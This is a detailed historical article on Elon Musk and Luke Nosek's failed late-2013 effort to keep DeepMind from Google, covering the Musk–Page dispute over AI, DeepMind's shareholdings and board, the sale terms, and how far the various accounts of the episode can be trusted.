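# Elon Musk and Luke Nosek's attempt to stop Google buying DeepMind, 2013–2014

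## DeepMind, its investors and the argument between Musk and Page

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. In late 2013 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla and held a small stake in DeepMind, tried to raise the money to buy it before Google could. Luke Nosek, a venture capitalist on DeepMind's board, worked with him. They failed, and Google bought the company in January 2014. In 2015 Musk helped to found a rival laboratory, OpenAI. He has traced that decision to an argument about the future of humanity with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive.

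### A company built to make AGI

The three founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In 2010 this was a strange thing to ask investors to fund. The AI programs that worked did one job each. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the rivalries behind modern AI, reports that half a century of research had brought nobody close to a machine with the range of a human brain, and that few people were interested in the field.

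Some of the people who took AGI seriously feared it. Hassabis, a 34-year-old neuroscientist who had also designed video games, had a connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher at the centre of a community preoccupied with the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky introduced him to Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. He told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting, planning to use chess to get Thiel's interest. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, agreed to invest £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million, and became the company's first major investors. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis later said he had to persuade Thiel to leave it in London, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than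 DeepMind's cofounders*.

The founders shared some of Yudkowsky's fears about AGI but set out to build it anyway, because they thought that people who understood the risks were the right people to do so. Suleyman has said that he saw no contradiction in this. That outlook was bound to attract investors who cared about more than financial returns.

Thiel had liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else would have invested in it, but by late 2012 he was unwilling to put in more money because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. This account comes from *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and the reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for that year. DeepMind could no longer count on its first backer for the large sums its research would need.

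With its investors' money, DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The program received the pixels on the screen and the score, but not the rules, and at first it pressed buttons more or less at random. A neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numerical connections, learned to estimate how many points would eventually follow from each possible move, and the program came to favour the moves with the highest estimates. In results that DeepMind published in 2013, the program played Pong, Breakout and Enduro better than human players. The games were trivial and a long way from AGI, but the researchers had used the same program for each of them without rewriting it. This showed, on a small scale, the kind of generality the founders had promised. Page saw a demonstration and, as Metz and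 colleagues put it, "wanted in".

### Musk's $5 million

Musk met Hassabis in 2012, at a conference organised by Thiel's fund. Hassabis then visited the SpaceX factory near Los Angeles, and the two talked in the canteen above the assembly lines. Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), gives the fullest account in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* and quotes Hassabis on the visit. Musk explained that he was building rockets for Mars so that human consciousness would survive if a world war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation ruined the Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, since machines could become more intelligent than people and might decide to dispose of them. In the version that Metz and colleagues give, Hassabis said the Mars plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists there. Musk was lost for words in both accounts,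 and in Isaacson's he was silent for almost a minute.

He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor what it was doing, Isaacson writes. Musk had given much the same reason in public years before Isaacson's account. In a CNBC interview that Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*, he said he had invested in DeepMind and another AI company, Vicarious, to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than for a return. When a presenter suggested Mars as an escape, Musk repeated Hassabis's canteen argument almost unchanged, replying that the AI "will chase us there pretty quickly", an exchange quoted in the forum post *[LINK] Elon Musk interested in AI safety*.

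Musk gave the interview in June 2014, five months after Google bought DeepMind, so it is a retrospective account of why he invested. But it predates OpenAI and the lawsuits that followed, so he had less reason then to shape the story. The investment broke his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run.

### Luke Nosek

Nosek had known Thiel since the 1990s. He co-founded PayPal, where he ran marketing and strategy, and after its sale he started Founders Fund with Thiel and Ken Howery. He also knew Musk through PayPal, which had merged with Musk's online bank. In 2008, before DeepMind existed, Nosek led the first venture investment in SpaceX, Musk's main company, and he has sat on its board ever since, according to *Luke Nosek*, a biography from the Milken Institute, a Californian think tank.

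Nosek also seems to have been DeepMind's advocate within Founders Fund. In a 2026 interview summarised by Shortform (2026), Mallaby credits him with championing the investment when most people considered AI a dead end. A summary of a historian's recollection is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with the fact that Nosek then took the board seat.

Nosek became a director of DeepMind on 23 February 2011 and resigned on 24 January 2014, according to *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, the company's entry in the official UK register at Companies House. The rest of the board resigned the same day, and their replacements included an attorney with an address at Google's headquarters. Nosek was therefore a director throughout the period in which he and Musk, who never had a seat on the board, tried to keep DeepMind from Google.

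### What the investors could and could not control

DeepMind had 16,406,358 shares at the time of the sale. Pulse reprinted an analysis of the company's annual return that lists the main holdings, and the percentages below are calculated from these.

| Holder | Shares | Part of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
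| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Everyone else | 6,371,137 | 38.8% |

Musk's 3% stake let him ask Hassabis how the work was going and expect an answer, and he could try to persuade other shareholders. That served him well if his purpose was to keep an eye on DeepMind, but it gave him no power to stop anything. If each share carried one vote, he would have needed the support of holders of just over 47% more to win a simple majority. He lost his shareholder's access to the research when Google bought the entire company. At the sale price of about $600 million that Pulse uses, and if every share fetched the same amount, his $5 million investment had grown to roughly $18 million.

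Founders Fund had more shares than any single founder. Pulse's article says that the fund held more than all three founders together, but its own figures contradict this. The founders had 5,039,683 shares between them, or 30.7%, while the fund and Musk together had 30.4%. Even if Founders Fund had fully backed Musk, the outcome of a shareholder vote would have depended on the remaining 39%. Investors of this kind often negotiate extra rights, such as a veto over a sale, but the share counts don't show whether any class of shares carried them.

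According to the register, DeepMind's founders did not always have a majority on its board, although a spokesperson later told the reporters that they "always held a board majority". For most of 2011 the directors were Hassabis, Nosek and David Gammon, so only one of the three was a founder. In December 2011 Gammon left, and Legg, Suleyman and the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn joined, which gave the founders three seats out of five. Bart Swanson, an executive, became the sixth director in June 2013. The founders therefore had exactly half the seats when Musk and Nosek tried to stop the sale, and could not have won a contested vote alone unless one of them had a casting vote. But Nosek had only one vote in six, and there is no sign that Tallinn or Swanson sided with him against the founders, so anyone who wanted to keep DeepMind from Google would have had to persuade Hassabis.

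### The argument with Page

Musk and Page had been friends for more than a decade. Musk often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto when he was in Silicon Valley, and Page joked to an earlier biographer that his friend was "kind of homeless". A few weeks after the canteen conversation, Musk told Page about DeepMind. On Mallaby's account he was boasting about his stake, and he may well have helped to bring about the purchase he later tried to prevent. He and Page also began to argue repeatedly, late at night, about what advanced AI would do to people. The best-known argument took place at one of Musk's birthday parties in the Napa Valley, in 2013 or 2015 depending on the source.

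Page's position was serious, and others have held it. As Isaacson tells it, he asked why it should matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence and even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution. If a machine could have the kind of consciousness that makes a human life valuable, why would its life be worth less? The physicist Max Tegmark reported a similar argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page calls digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thinks it would be wrong to restrain it. Metz and colleagues add another argument, that humans will eventually merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence will compete for resources until the best of them win. This is weaker than the argument about consciousness, because a mind could be good at getting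 resources without its existence being worth anything.

Musk answered that without safeguards AI systems might replace humans and make the species irrelevant or extinct. He said human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe and people should not let it go out. Page thought this sentimental and called him a speciesist, someone who favours their own species. The word comes from animal ethics, where philosophers have used it since the 1970s to compare indifference to animal suffering with racism. Musk accepted the label: "Well, yes, I am pro-human."

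Musk and Page disagreed about how dangerous AI was and whether the worst outcome would be bad. Musk complained that Page would not take the danger seriously, and told CNBC in 2023 that Page had been "quite cavalier about it", according to *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023). Page's argument about the outcome depended largely on whether the machines would be conscious. Someone could agree that a conscious machine would matter as much as a person and still want strong safeguards, because nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and a world lost to machines with no inner life would contain nothing that either man valued. As far as anyone has reported, Musk did not make this reply. He instead defended loyalty to one's own kind, which is harder to argue for.

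Musk omitted the condition when he testified in April 2026 in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes him as saying that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page "said that would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". This goes further than the philosophical position that conscious machines might be worthy successors, because it accepts everyone's death as long as some software keeps running. Only Musk attributes that view to Page in those terms.

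Page has left almost nothing in his own words to compare with these three accounts. Isaacson had long access to Musk. SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0* notes that Tegmark is Musk's personal friend and runs an institute that Musk has advised and funded. The New York Times reporters are the most independent of the three, having spoken to more than 80 people, including two guests from the party. When Page discussed AI in a 2014 interview quoted in *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (Dowd, 2014), he talked about jobs and a coming "time of abundance" in which people would have more time for their families. That same year he told a TED audience that he would rather leave his money to Musk than to charity, and described Musk's wish "to back up humanity" on Mars as a worthy goal. That would be an odd remark if he were indifferent to whether humanity survives. Still, three separate accounts agree that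 he regarded digital minds as humanity's legitimate heirs, and it is reasonable to believe that he did.

### Two objections in one warning

Musk had two objections to Google owning DeepMind, and he has seldom distinguished between them. He thought Page should not be in charge of AGI, because Page had the wrong values and too little fear of it. He also thought no single company should control AGI, whoever ran it.

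Musk's recorded objection in 2013 was to Page. In Isaacson's account, Musk told Hassabis that winter, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." His statements about the concentration of power in AI date from the founding of OpenAI or later. He told Isaacson that he had wanted an AI "not controlled by any one person or corporation". In 2023 he described the world before OpenAI as "unipolar", with Google and DeepMind holding about three-quarters of all AI talent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his testimony that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent, with nothing to counterbalance it. He may have thought the same in 2013, when Google was already hiring leading AI researchers. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he became concerned about Google's advantage because of what Page had called him.

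A different owner, such as Musk, would have resolved the objection to Page. But the objection to concentration would have remained if Musk had owned DeepMind, because a leading AGI laboratory would still have been under one man's control. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book asks whether Musk's fear of corporate control was really a fear of Google in particular, given that he has since merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

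## How Google bought DeepMind and how Musk and Nosek tried to stop it

DeepMind came up for sale because it was short of money and richer companies were trying to hire its researchers. Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent. In late 2012, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students invited technology companies to bid for their services. Their neural network had just recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. DeepMind took part but soon dropped out, as Metz and colleagues report. Google won at $44 million, or nearly $15 million a person.

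Only a few dozen specialists worked in the field at the time, and many of them had joined DeepMind, which paid them about $100,000 a year. Olson (2025) writes in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of her book *Supremacy*, that Google and Facebook offered several times as much. Legg told her that well-known people phoned his researchers unexpectedly and offered to triple their pay. One former employee said that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, was among the callers. Another former employee thought that DeepMind had to sell or its rivals would tear it apart.

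The company's investors would not fund a contest like that. DeepMind had set out to raise $65 million with Founders Fund in the lead, but Nosek called Hassabis and Suleyman to say that his partners no longer wanted to lead. These details come from tianpan.co (2026), an unofficial summary of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* that gets some other facts wrong. Suleyman turned to Solina Chau, who invested in technology for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and she put in $13.6 million. Founders Fund contributed $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. Around this time Suleyman liked to say that Thiel, Chau and Musk were all billionaires backing DeepMind, which he later admitted was a bluff.

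### From Page's approach to the announcement

According to Mallaby, Page approached Hassabis in June 2013 at Musk's birthday party. As they walked in the grounds of a rented castle, Page said it would take Hassabis most of a career to build the computing infrastructure that AGI would need, which Google already had. He asked, "Why don't you take advantage of what I've already created?" Both men already believed AGI was worth building. Page's father had worked on AI as an academic, and Page told Hassabis that he had thought of Google as an AI company since he started it in a friend's garage in 1998.

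Google's interest probably began before the party. Three people told Metz and colleagues that Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012. Olson writes that Google first raised a purchase at the end of 2013, but she also describes several months of tense negotiation before the sale in January, so the talks must have started by the autumn, as Mallaby says. The dates are compatible if Google was watching DeepMind in 2012, Page made a personal approach in June 2013 and formal talks followed.

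Hassabis also talked to Facebook that autumn. Mallaby said at a Council on Foreign Relations book launch that Hassabis did not really like Zuckerberg and wanted a second buyer mainly to hurry Google along. Over dinner at Zuckerberg's house in Palo Alto, Hassabis tested Zuckerberg's enthusiasm for AI by bringing up virtual reality, augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis later said that he had been looking for a buyer who could see why AI would matter more than the rest.

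Sources disagree about what Facebook offered. A person familiar with the proposal told Olson that it was $800 million, before the bonuses that buyers usually pay founders to stay. According to tianpan.co's summary of Mallaby, Facebook offered less per share than Google and made up for it with large bonuses for the founders. Metz and colleagues report only that the founders would have received more. If Olson's source is right, the founders turned down a better price for every shareholder, including Musk, whereas in Mallaby's account they gave up their own money and the other investors did better with Google.

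Zuckerberg also refused the founders' conditions, which were a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an outside safety board to oversee any AGI the company built. The board was Suleyman's idea, and Olson writes that he had to persuade Hassabis and Legg to support it. London lawyers drafted an agreement that gave the board control over a future AGI, and Hassabis and Suleyman intended to choose the board's members. Page accepted this, even though it could have stopped Google from profiting fully from DeepMind. He gave up little at the time, because AGI did not exist. According to tianpan.co, the board's powers were wider and covered the use of DeepMind's technology anywhere in Google, and the founders also secured the right to stay in London and run their own research.

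In late December 2013, Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, inspected DeepMind's code. The acquisition was announced on 26 January 2014, two days after the board resigned.

### The price

DeepMind had no product or revenue, so Google based its price on the staff. Don Harrison, who led the negotiations for Google, proposed about $10 million for each of 30 to 40 core researchers, or $300 million to $400 million in total. Suleyman had expected a figure like this. He had at first avoided discussing valuation and talked instead about research budgets, hiring and computing power, so that Google would think of DeepMind as a long-term programme. He and Hassabis replied that the company was worth about twice Harrison's total.

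The founders had a good argument, since Google had paid nearly 50% more per head for Hinton and his students a year earlier. They also had interest from Facebook, and Zuckerberg later acknowledged with good humour that Hassabis had used him to get a better deal. Olson and Metz et al. both put the final price at $650 million, which was within the range the founders had asked for and came to between $16 million and $22 million for each core researcher.

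Other reports put the price as low as $400 million, and Fortune (2023) gives $500 million. Google did not announce a price, so reporters relied on sources. Currency may explain part of the discrepancy, because Mallaby gives the price as £400 million, which he converts to $658 million, and a reporter who heard "400 million" could easily have assumed dollars. The figure may instead have come from someone who knew about the early talks but not how they ended, since $400 million was the top of Harrison's opening range.

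### The closet call and the search for money

Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google was planning to buy DeepMind. According to Isaacson, who gives the fullest account, Musk and Nosek tried to raise the money to stop it. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis, and Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI.

Musk's attempt came very late. Page had been courting Hassabis for six months, and Google's engineers were either reading DeepMind's code or about to. Even if Musk heard the news on December 1, he had only eight weeks before the announcement to find several hundred million dollars and change Hassabis's mind. Google had probably settled its main terms well before the announcement.

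Nobody has explained why Musk heard about the sale talks so late. Page had made his approach at Musk's party, and Nosek sat on DeepMind's board, where he could expect to learn of any serious talks. The founders may have told their directors very little until the deal was nearly done, or Nosek may have kept the board's business confidential until he decided to act.

None of these accounts gives a sum or names a backer other than Musk and Nosek. According to tianpan.co, no term sheet (a short document setting out a deal's main terms) from the effort ever reached DeepMind's board. Mallaby writes that Musk tried to buy the company but doesn't describe any terms.

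Olson is the exception. A person familiar with the matter told her that Musk offered to buy DeepMind with shares in Tesla, his electric car company. She adds that Musk wanted Tesla to be first with self-driving cars, and that DeepMind would have brought him a team of elite AI researchers. The founders "declined his offer too", she writes in a passage that her publisher, Pan Macmillan, quotes. Olson places this offer before Google's first email to Hassabis, whereas Isaacson writes that Musk was reacting to Google's plan. Musk may have made two separate attempts, or Olson's source may have remembered the order wrongly. If Musk did make an earlier offer, he wanted DeepMind before he had any reason to keep it from Page.

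In 2013 Musk verbally agreed to sell Tesla to Google for $6 billion, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk almost sold Tesla to Google in 2013 for $6 billion*, which drew on an earlier biography. He evidently trusted Page with a car company, so his objection at the end of that year was specifically about AI. The planned sale also helps explain why Tesla shares might not have appealed to DeepMind's founders. If it had gone through, they would have been paid in shares of a company Google owned.

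### Why Hassabis chose Google

Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations event that Hassabis told Musk he lacked the computers. Training large neural networks takes a great deal of computing power. Google had spent years building data centres, and in 2013 Musk, who made cars and rockets, had nothing comparable. The LessWrong reviewer complains in *Book review* that Mallaby's book explains little about why DeepMind turned Musk down, but also concludes that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

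It was also unclear whether Musk could have found the money. Nosek's firm had recently declined to lead a $65 million round, and matching Google's price would have taken ten times as much. DeepMind would then have needed more money for research. By Mallaby's estimate, Google went on to put nearly a billion dollars a year into its work in London. If Musk and Nosek had bought the company with borrowed or pooled money, it would have had to start raising more almost at once. Hassabis was tired of fundraising and resented the time it took from his research. He was not enthusiastic about joining Google, but he thought it would let him get back to work.

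Musk was asking Hassabis to worry about the character of the man who would control AI, but the founders also had doubts about Musk himself. Olson writes that they valued his money and connections but did not trust him enough to put him in charge of AGI. He had a reputation in the industry as a capricious boss who fired people for no clear reason.

The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, later showed that an independent AI laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty. This is true, but much of that money came from large technology companies. Metz and colleagues report that OpenAI urgently needed new financing after Musk left in 2018 and closed a deal with Microsoft in 2019, and that Anthropic took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Both also had language models to show investors by then, while in 2013 DeepMind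 had a program that played Atari games. An independent DeepMind might have survived on money from Google's competitors, but it is hard to see how Musk and Nosek could have promised Hassabis that during an hour-long Skype call.

Hassabis's reasoning about money has held up well. Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue long-term research without worrying much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). OpenAI, by comparison, was projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026 and had begun testing advertising.

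### What became of the conditions

The conditions have held up badly, which is the best evidence that Musk was right to warn Hassabis. The safety board met once, in 2015, and Google then told the founders that it no longer wanted one. It argued that the board was legally unworkable and that some members had conflicts of interest, since Musk, for example, was planning to support other AI projects. Olson reports that some board members found these arguments absurd and suspected that Google simply did not want to give up control of a profitable technology.

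Google offered the founders another kind of protection instead. It was about to reorganise as Alphabet, a holding company whose divisions would operate more like separate businesses. Executives told Hassabis and his colleagues that these divisions could have their own budgets, boards and even outside investors. The two sides discussed this for a year and a half. Google's life sciences division, Verily, became a separate company, but DeepMind did not.

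Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to make DeepMind independent again. They persuaded Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the company go, as Axios recounts from Mallaby's book. Google ended the talks on greater independence in 2021. Hoffman's pledge was more than Google had paid for the whole company, but the founders, who could choose between buyers in 2013, now needed Google's agreement.

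The ban on military use lasted longer. By 2024 DeepMind researchers were circulating an open letter against the company's involvement in military contracts, in which they cited the terms of the sale. In 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the pledge not to use AI for weapons, which was the public commitment closest to the founders' condition. This does not prove that Google broke its agreement with the founders, because the principles were a company-wide policy and the founders' condition was part of a private agreement about DeepMind's technology.

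Hassabis has since played down the loss of the safety board. Even if a company has one, he said, "it probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He may be right, given that OpenAI's board tried to remove its chief executive in 2023 and gave way within five days under pressure from investors and employees. But he is also defending a deal that gave him resources but lost him the guarantees, which he spent years trying to replace with something stronger.

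Musk was right that Hassabis should worry about Google's control, though Page's beliefs about digital minds had little effect on the outcome. Page agreed to a safety board when Zuckerberg would not. The reviewer traces the later friction to Sundar Pichai, who succeeded Page as head of Google, and suggests that Google's founders understood the future of AI better but were too inactive in the company to make a difference. A large company took back control of a valuable asset, as it might have under almost any chief executive. This supports Musk's objection to concentrated power much more than his objection to Page. The reviewer found conflicting impressions of which buyer promised DeepMind more autonomy, but no account of the attempt describes Musk offering the founders a safety board or a ban on military use.

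## How far the accounts of the attempt can be trusted

Only Musk, Nosek and Hassabis took part in the call from the closet, so anyone else who describes it must have heard about it from one of them, directly or through someone else. Musk knew his own motives and whom he had asked for money. Hassabis knew what Musk said to him and why he turned Musk down, but he may have known little about the search for backers. Nosek was best placed to know what happened, because he was helping Musk while sitting on DeepMind's board, but none of the main accounts quotes him.

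### The first two reports

The first public report of the attempt came almost ten years later, in *Elon Musk Tries to Direct AI—Again* (Jin, 2023), a May 2023 Wall Street Journal article that Kanebridge News reprinted. Citing "people familiar with the talks", Jin wrote that Musk had launched a "last-minute bid" for DeepMind in late 2013 and lost out to Google. Other unnamed people, described as familiar with Musk's thinking, told Jin that he wanted to steer the laboratory's research and had told associates he did not trust Page to oversee advanced AI. Musk, Page and Google did not respond to Jin's requests for comment. The article does not mention Nosek, the party or the closet.

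All three appeared four months later, when Time published its extract from Isaacson's biography. Isaacson quotes Hassabis by name about his first meeting with Musk, but he does not name Hassabis or Nosek as a source for the call. He tends to introduce people's recollections in the present tense, with "Hassabis says" or "Musk says", but he narrates the closet scene without attributing it to anyone. He quotes only one sentence from the hour-long call, and it is Musk's. Hassabis would probably have remembered his own answer, which Isaacson doesn't give. Musk is therefore the most likely source, although Isaacson may have checked the story with the others.

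Mallaby writes that Hassabis told Musk he lacked the computers. This is the best evidence that Hassabis also remembers Musk trying to talk him out of the sale. The investment site 24/7 Wall St. gives the same reason in *Why Demis Hassabis Ignored Elon Musk and Sold DeepMind to Google* (2026), but that article was written twelve years after the sale and is not a first-hand account.

It is hard to tell how independent Jin's sources were of Isaacson's. Some of them may have been associates of Musk who knew only what he had told them. But Jin also reported what had and had not come before DeepMind's board, and a source who knew that probably had a connection to the company.

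Jin's unnamed sources can be compared with Musk on one point. Musk had tweeted that he gave OpenAI about $100 million, but people familiar with the figure told Jin that it was less than $50 million. Musk later conceded under oath, in a pretrial deposition, that he "was mistaken". His amended complaint put the sum at about $44.8 million, according to PoweredbyAI's *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition, saying 'nobody committed suicide because of Grok'*. The people who told Jin about the donation may not be the ones who told him about DeepMind, but his article was right about a figure that Musk had overstated by a factor of about two.

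Two other accounts leave the attempt out. Metz and colleagues describe Musk as "angry at his loss of DeepMind", but the syndicated version of their article has nothing about him trying to buy it. That omission is weak evidence against the story, because newspapers often cut syndicated articles and the attempt was no longer news by December 2023. A published extract from Mallaby's book also omits the attempt, but the full book includes it.

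### The complaint copies the biography

Musk sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. Paragraphs 34 to 40 of his *Complaint* (2024), which the law firm Irell & Manella drafted, recount the story of Hassabis, Page, Nosek and the call. The wording shows that his lawyers were working from Isaacson. This makes the account less valuable as evidence, although one of the three participants was now putting his name to the story in a court document.

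In the Time extract, Isaacson paraphrases Musk's argument to Page: without safeguards, AI systems "might replace humans, making our species irrelevant or even extinct". Musk's lawyers put Isaacson's words in quotation marks in the complaint and presented them as what Musk said. The complaint even has the same stray hyphen between "intelligence" and "systems" that Time had printed. The lawyers also put quotation marks around Isaacson's narration of Page's reply about "the next stage of evolution". They used Isaacson's unusual spelling, "specist", and gave Musk's answer as "Well, yes, I am pro-human", without the profanity that follows it in Time.

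The clearest case is the complaint's account of what Musk did after the sale. According to the complaint, he began "hosting his own series of dinner discussions on ways to counter Google". The lawyers put these words in quotation marks but name no speaker. The third-person wording suggests that Musk is not being quoted. The words are his biographer's, and the lawyers copied them without giving the source.

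The rest of the passage follows Isaacson closely, with small changes of wording. The "passionate debate" with Page became a "passionate exchange", and the attempt to put together "financing" became an attempt to put together "funding". The lawyers left out the party and the closet, perhaps because these details would have made a grave warning about the future of humanity sound a little comic. They also left out that Musk owned shares in DeepMind and that Nosek was one of its directors. In describing conversations that began around 2012, they called Page the chief executive of Alphabet, a company that did not exist until 2015.

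Musk's lawyers added motives that suited his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. In Isaacson's account, Musk objects to Larry Page. In the complaint, he also fears that Page could hide the technology's design "behind closed doors", and that AGI would be especially dangerous in the hands of "a closed, for-profit company like Google". Secrecy and profit were the two things he was accusing OpenAI of having embraced. He may well have objected to both in 2013, but the complaint is poor evidence that he did, because his lawyers wrote it to win a case about openness.

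A complaint proves only that the plaintiff has made certain allegations, which he intends to prove later and ordinarily does not have to swear to. Musk made his "upon information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but do not claim to know at first hand. His lawyers applied the phrase to the whole document, including the statement that Musk used to live in California, so its use for a call in which Musk himself did the talking is not evidence of how well he remembered the call.

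The complaint shows that Musk was willing to adopt Isaacson's version as his own. He could easily have left out the story of Nosek and the funding if he thought it was wrong. But if Musk was Isaacson's source, the complaint does not independently confirm the biography.

### What Musk said under oath

Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a pleading, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side's lawyer can confront him with documents. Musk testified over three days in Oakland in April 2026. All the reporters who covered his testimony describe him talking about Google or Page, but none mentions the attempt, Nosek or the call.

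Delouya, Gold and Maruf's CNN summary of all three days, *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*, puts DeepMind "at the root of it all", but only as the rival Musk wanted OpenAI to catch. Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* says Musk was most animated when recalling his conversations with Page, then goes straight to the early days of OpenAI. In his deposition, Musk called those conversations "alarming" because Page "did not seem to be taking AI safety seriously". No sworn account of the attempt from Musk, Nosek or Hassabis has been reported, though a transcript might contain a passing reference that the reporters thought too minor to print.

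The lawyers had reasons to avoid the subject. The jury had to decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, and a failed bid for DeepMind two years before the charity existed had little to do with that. Raising it could also have embarrassed Musk, who would have had to explain why he tried to buy one for-profit AI laboratory before objecting to another. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had more direct evidence on that point. He showed that Musk had proposed a for-profit entity in 2015, before OpenAI's launch, and that Musk's advisers had registered a for-profit corporation in OpenAI's name in 2017.

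Testimony about the attempt might not have settled much anyway. TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, a repost of an Ars Technica report, describes Musk repeatedly appearing dishonest as Savitt produced documents that contradicted him. No such document about the events of 2013 is known, so neither side could have tested his memory of them this way. The verdict did not help either, because the jury accepted the defence that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

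### Whether the attempt reached DeepMind's board

The claim that the attempt never reached DeepMind's board comes from the Journal. The people familiar with the talks told Jin that Musk's interest in buying the company was informal and did not get that far. In September 2023, Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* retold Isaacson's story and added that the "last-minute attempt" had "never even reached the company's board". "Last-minute" was Jin's word, and the only support the article gave was that the attempt had been "previously documented". The line about a term sheet in tianpan.co's summary may come from Mallaby's own research or repeat the Journal's claim.

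Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because two of DeepMind's six directors, Nosek and Hassabis, were on the call. Jin's sources presumably meant that nobody put a formal proposal to the board as a whole. This is plausible, and it would explain why no account of the closet call includes a price, but it doesn't fit well with Jin's use of the word "bid" in the same article. People close to Google or DeepMind had some reason to make a rival's approach sound slight, and Musk had reason to make it sound serious. Because the sources are unnamed, it is impossible to know which of these people Jin was hearing from.

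Other outlets added details as they repeated the story. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, credited the Journal with a report that Google had "outbid" Musk in negotiations, which implies that he named a sum. Jin wrote only that Musk lost out. When Musk sued, Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission* reported that, according to the lawsuit, Musk had "recruited" Nosek. The complaint, like Isaacson's account, describes the two men only as acting together. Nosek may have told Musk about Google, in which case Nosek could have recruited Musk.

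### When Page called Musk a speciesist

The quarrel with Page is much better documented than the attempt, but the accounts still disagree about when it happened. Isaacson places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party in the Napa Valley. Metz and colleagues place it in July 2015, during a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday at a Napa resort. In their account, Musk and Page sat down by a fire pit after dinner on the first night, and some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen.

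Isaacson's version also conflicts with Mallaby's on where Musk held his 2013 birthday party. Mallaby puts the June party, at which Page approached Hassabis, in a rented castle in New York State, while Isaacson puts it on the opposite side of the country. Unless Musk held two parties for that birthday, Isaacson has either the year or the place wrong.

Musk has not been consistent either. His lawyers dated the exchange to 2013, as Isaacson does, and may have taken the date from him. Musk testified that it happened in 2015, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026) and Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI*. He also changed the setting. Katie Baker, who was in court for The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026), heard him tell the jury about a conversation at Page's home, with no party. She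 found his account so muddled that she doubted she would have followed it without already knowing the story. Musk had also described late-night talks at Page's house to the television host Tucker Carlson in 2023.

The best explanation is that the two men had this argument many times and that Page used the word more than once. The quarrel that people remember, in front of guests, almost certainly took place in 2015. Two of the guests spoke to Metz and colleagues, and the date fits the course of the friendship. Page was still praising Musk in public in 2014 and still coming to his parties in 2015. Musk later called the insult "the last straw", and Metz and colleagues write that the two stopped speaking soon after that summer. Dawn reported that Musk gave a different reason in court, testifying that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI.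 That also suggests the break came in 2015 or later, since OpenAI did not exist before then.

Isaacson may have conflated two birthday parties. Page was a guest at both, and both are part of the DeepMind story, so someone recalling them about a decade later could easily attach the argument from one to the year of the other. Tegmark's book does not settle the date, but it came out in 2017, while Musk was still funding OpenAI, so he cannot have invented the disagreement with Page for his lawsuit.

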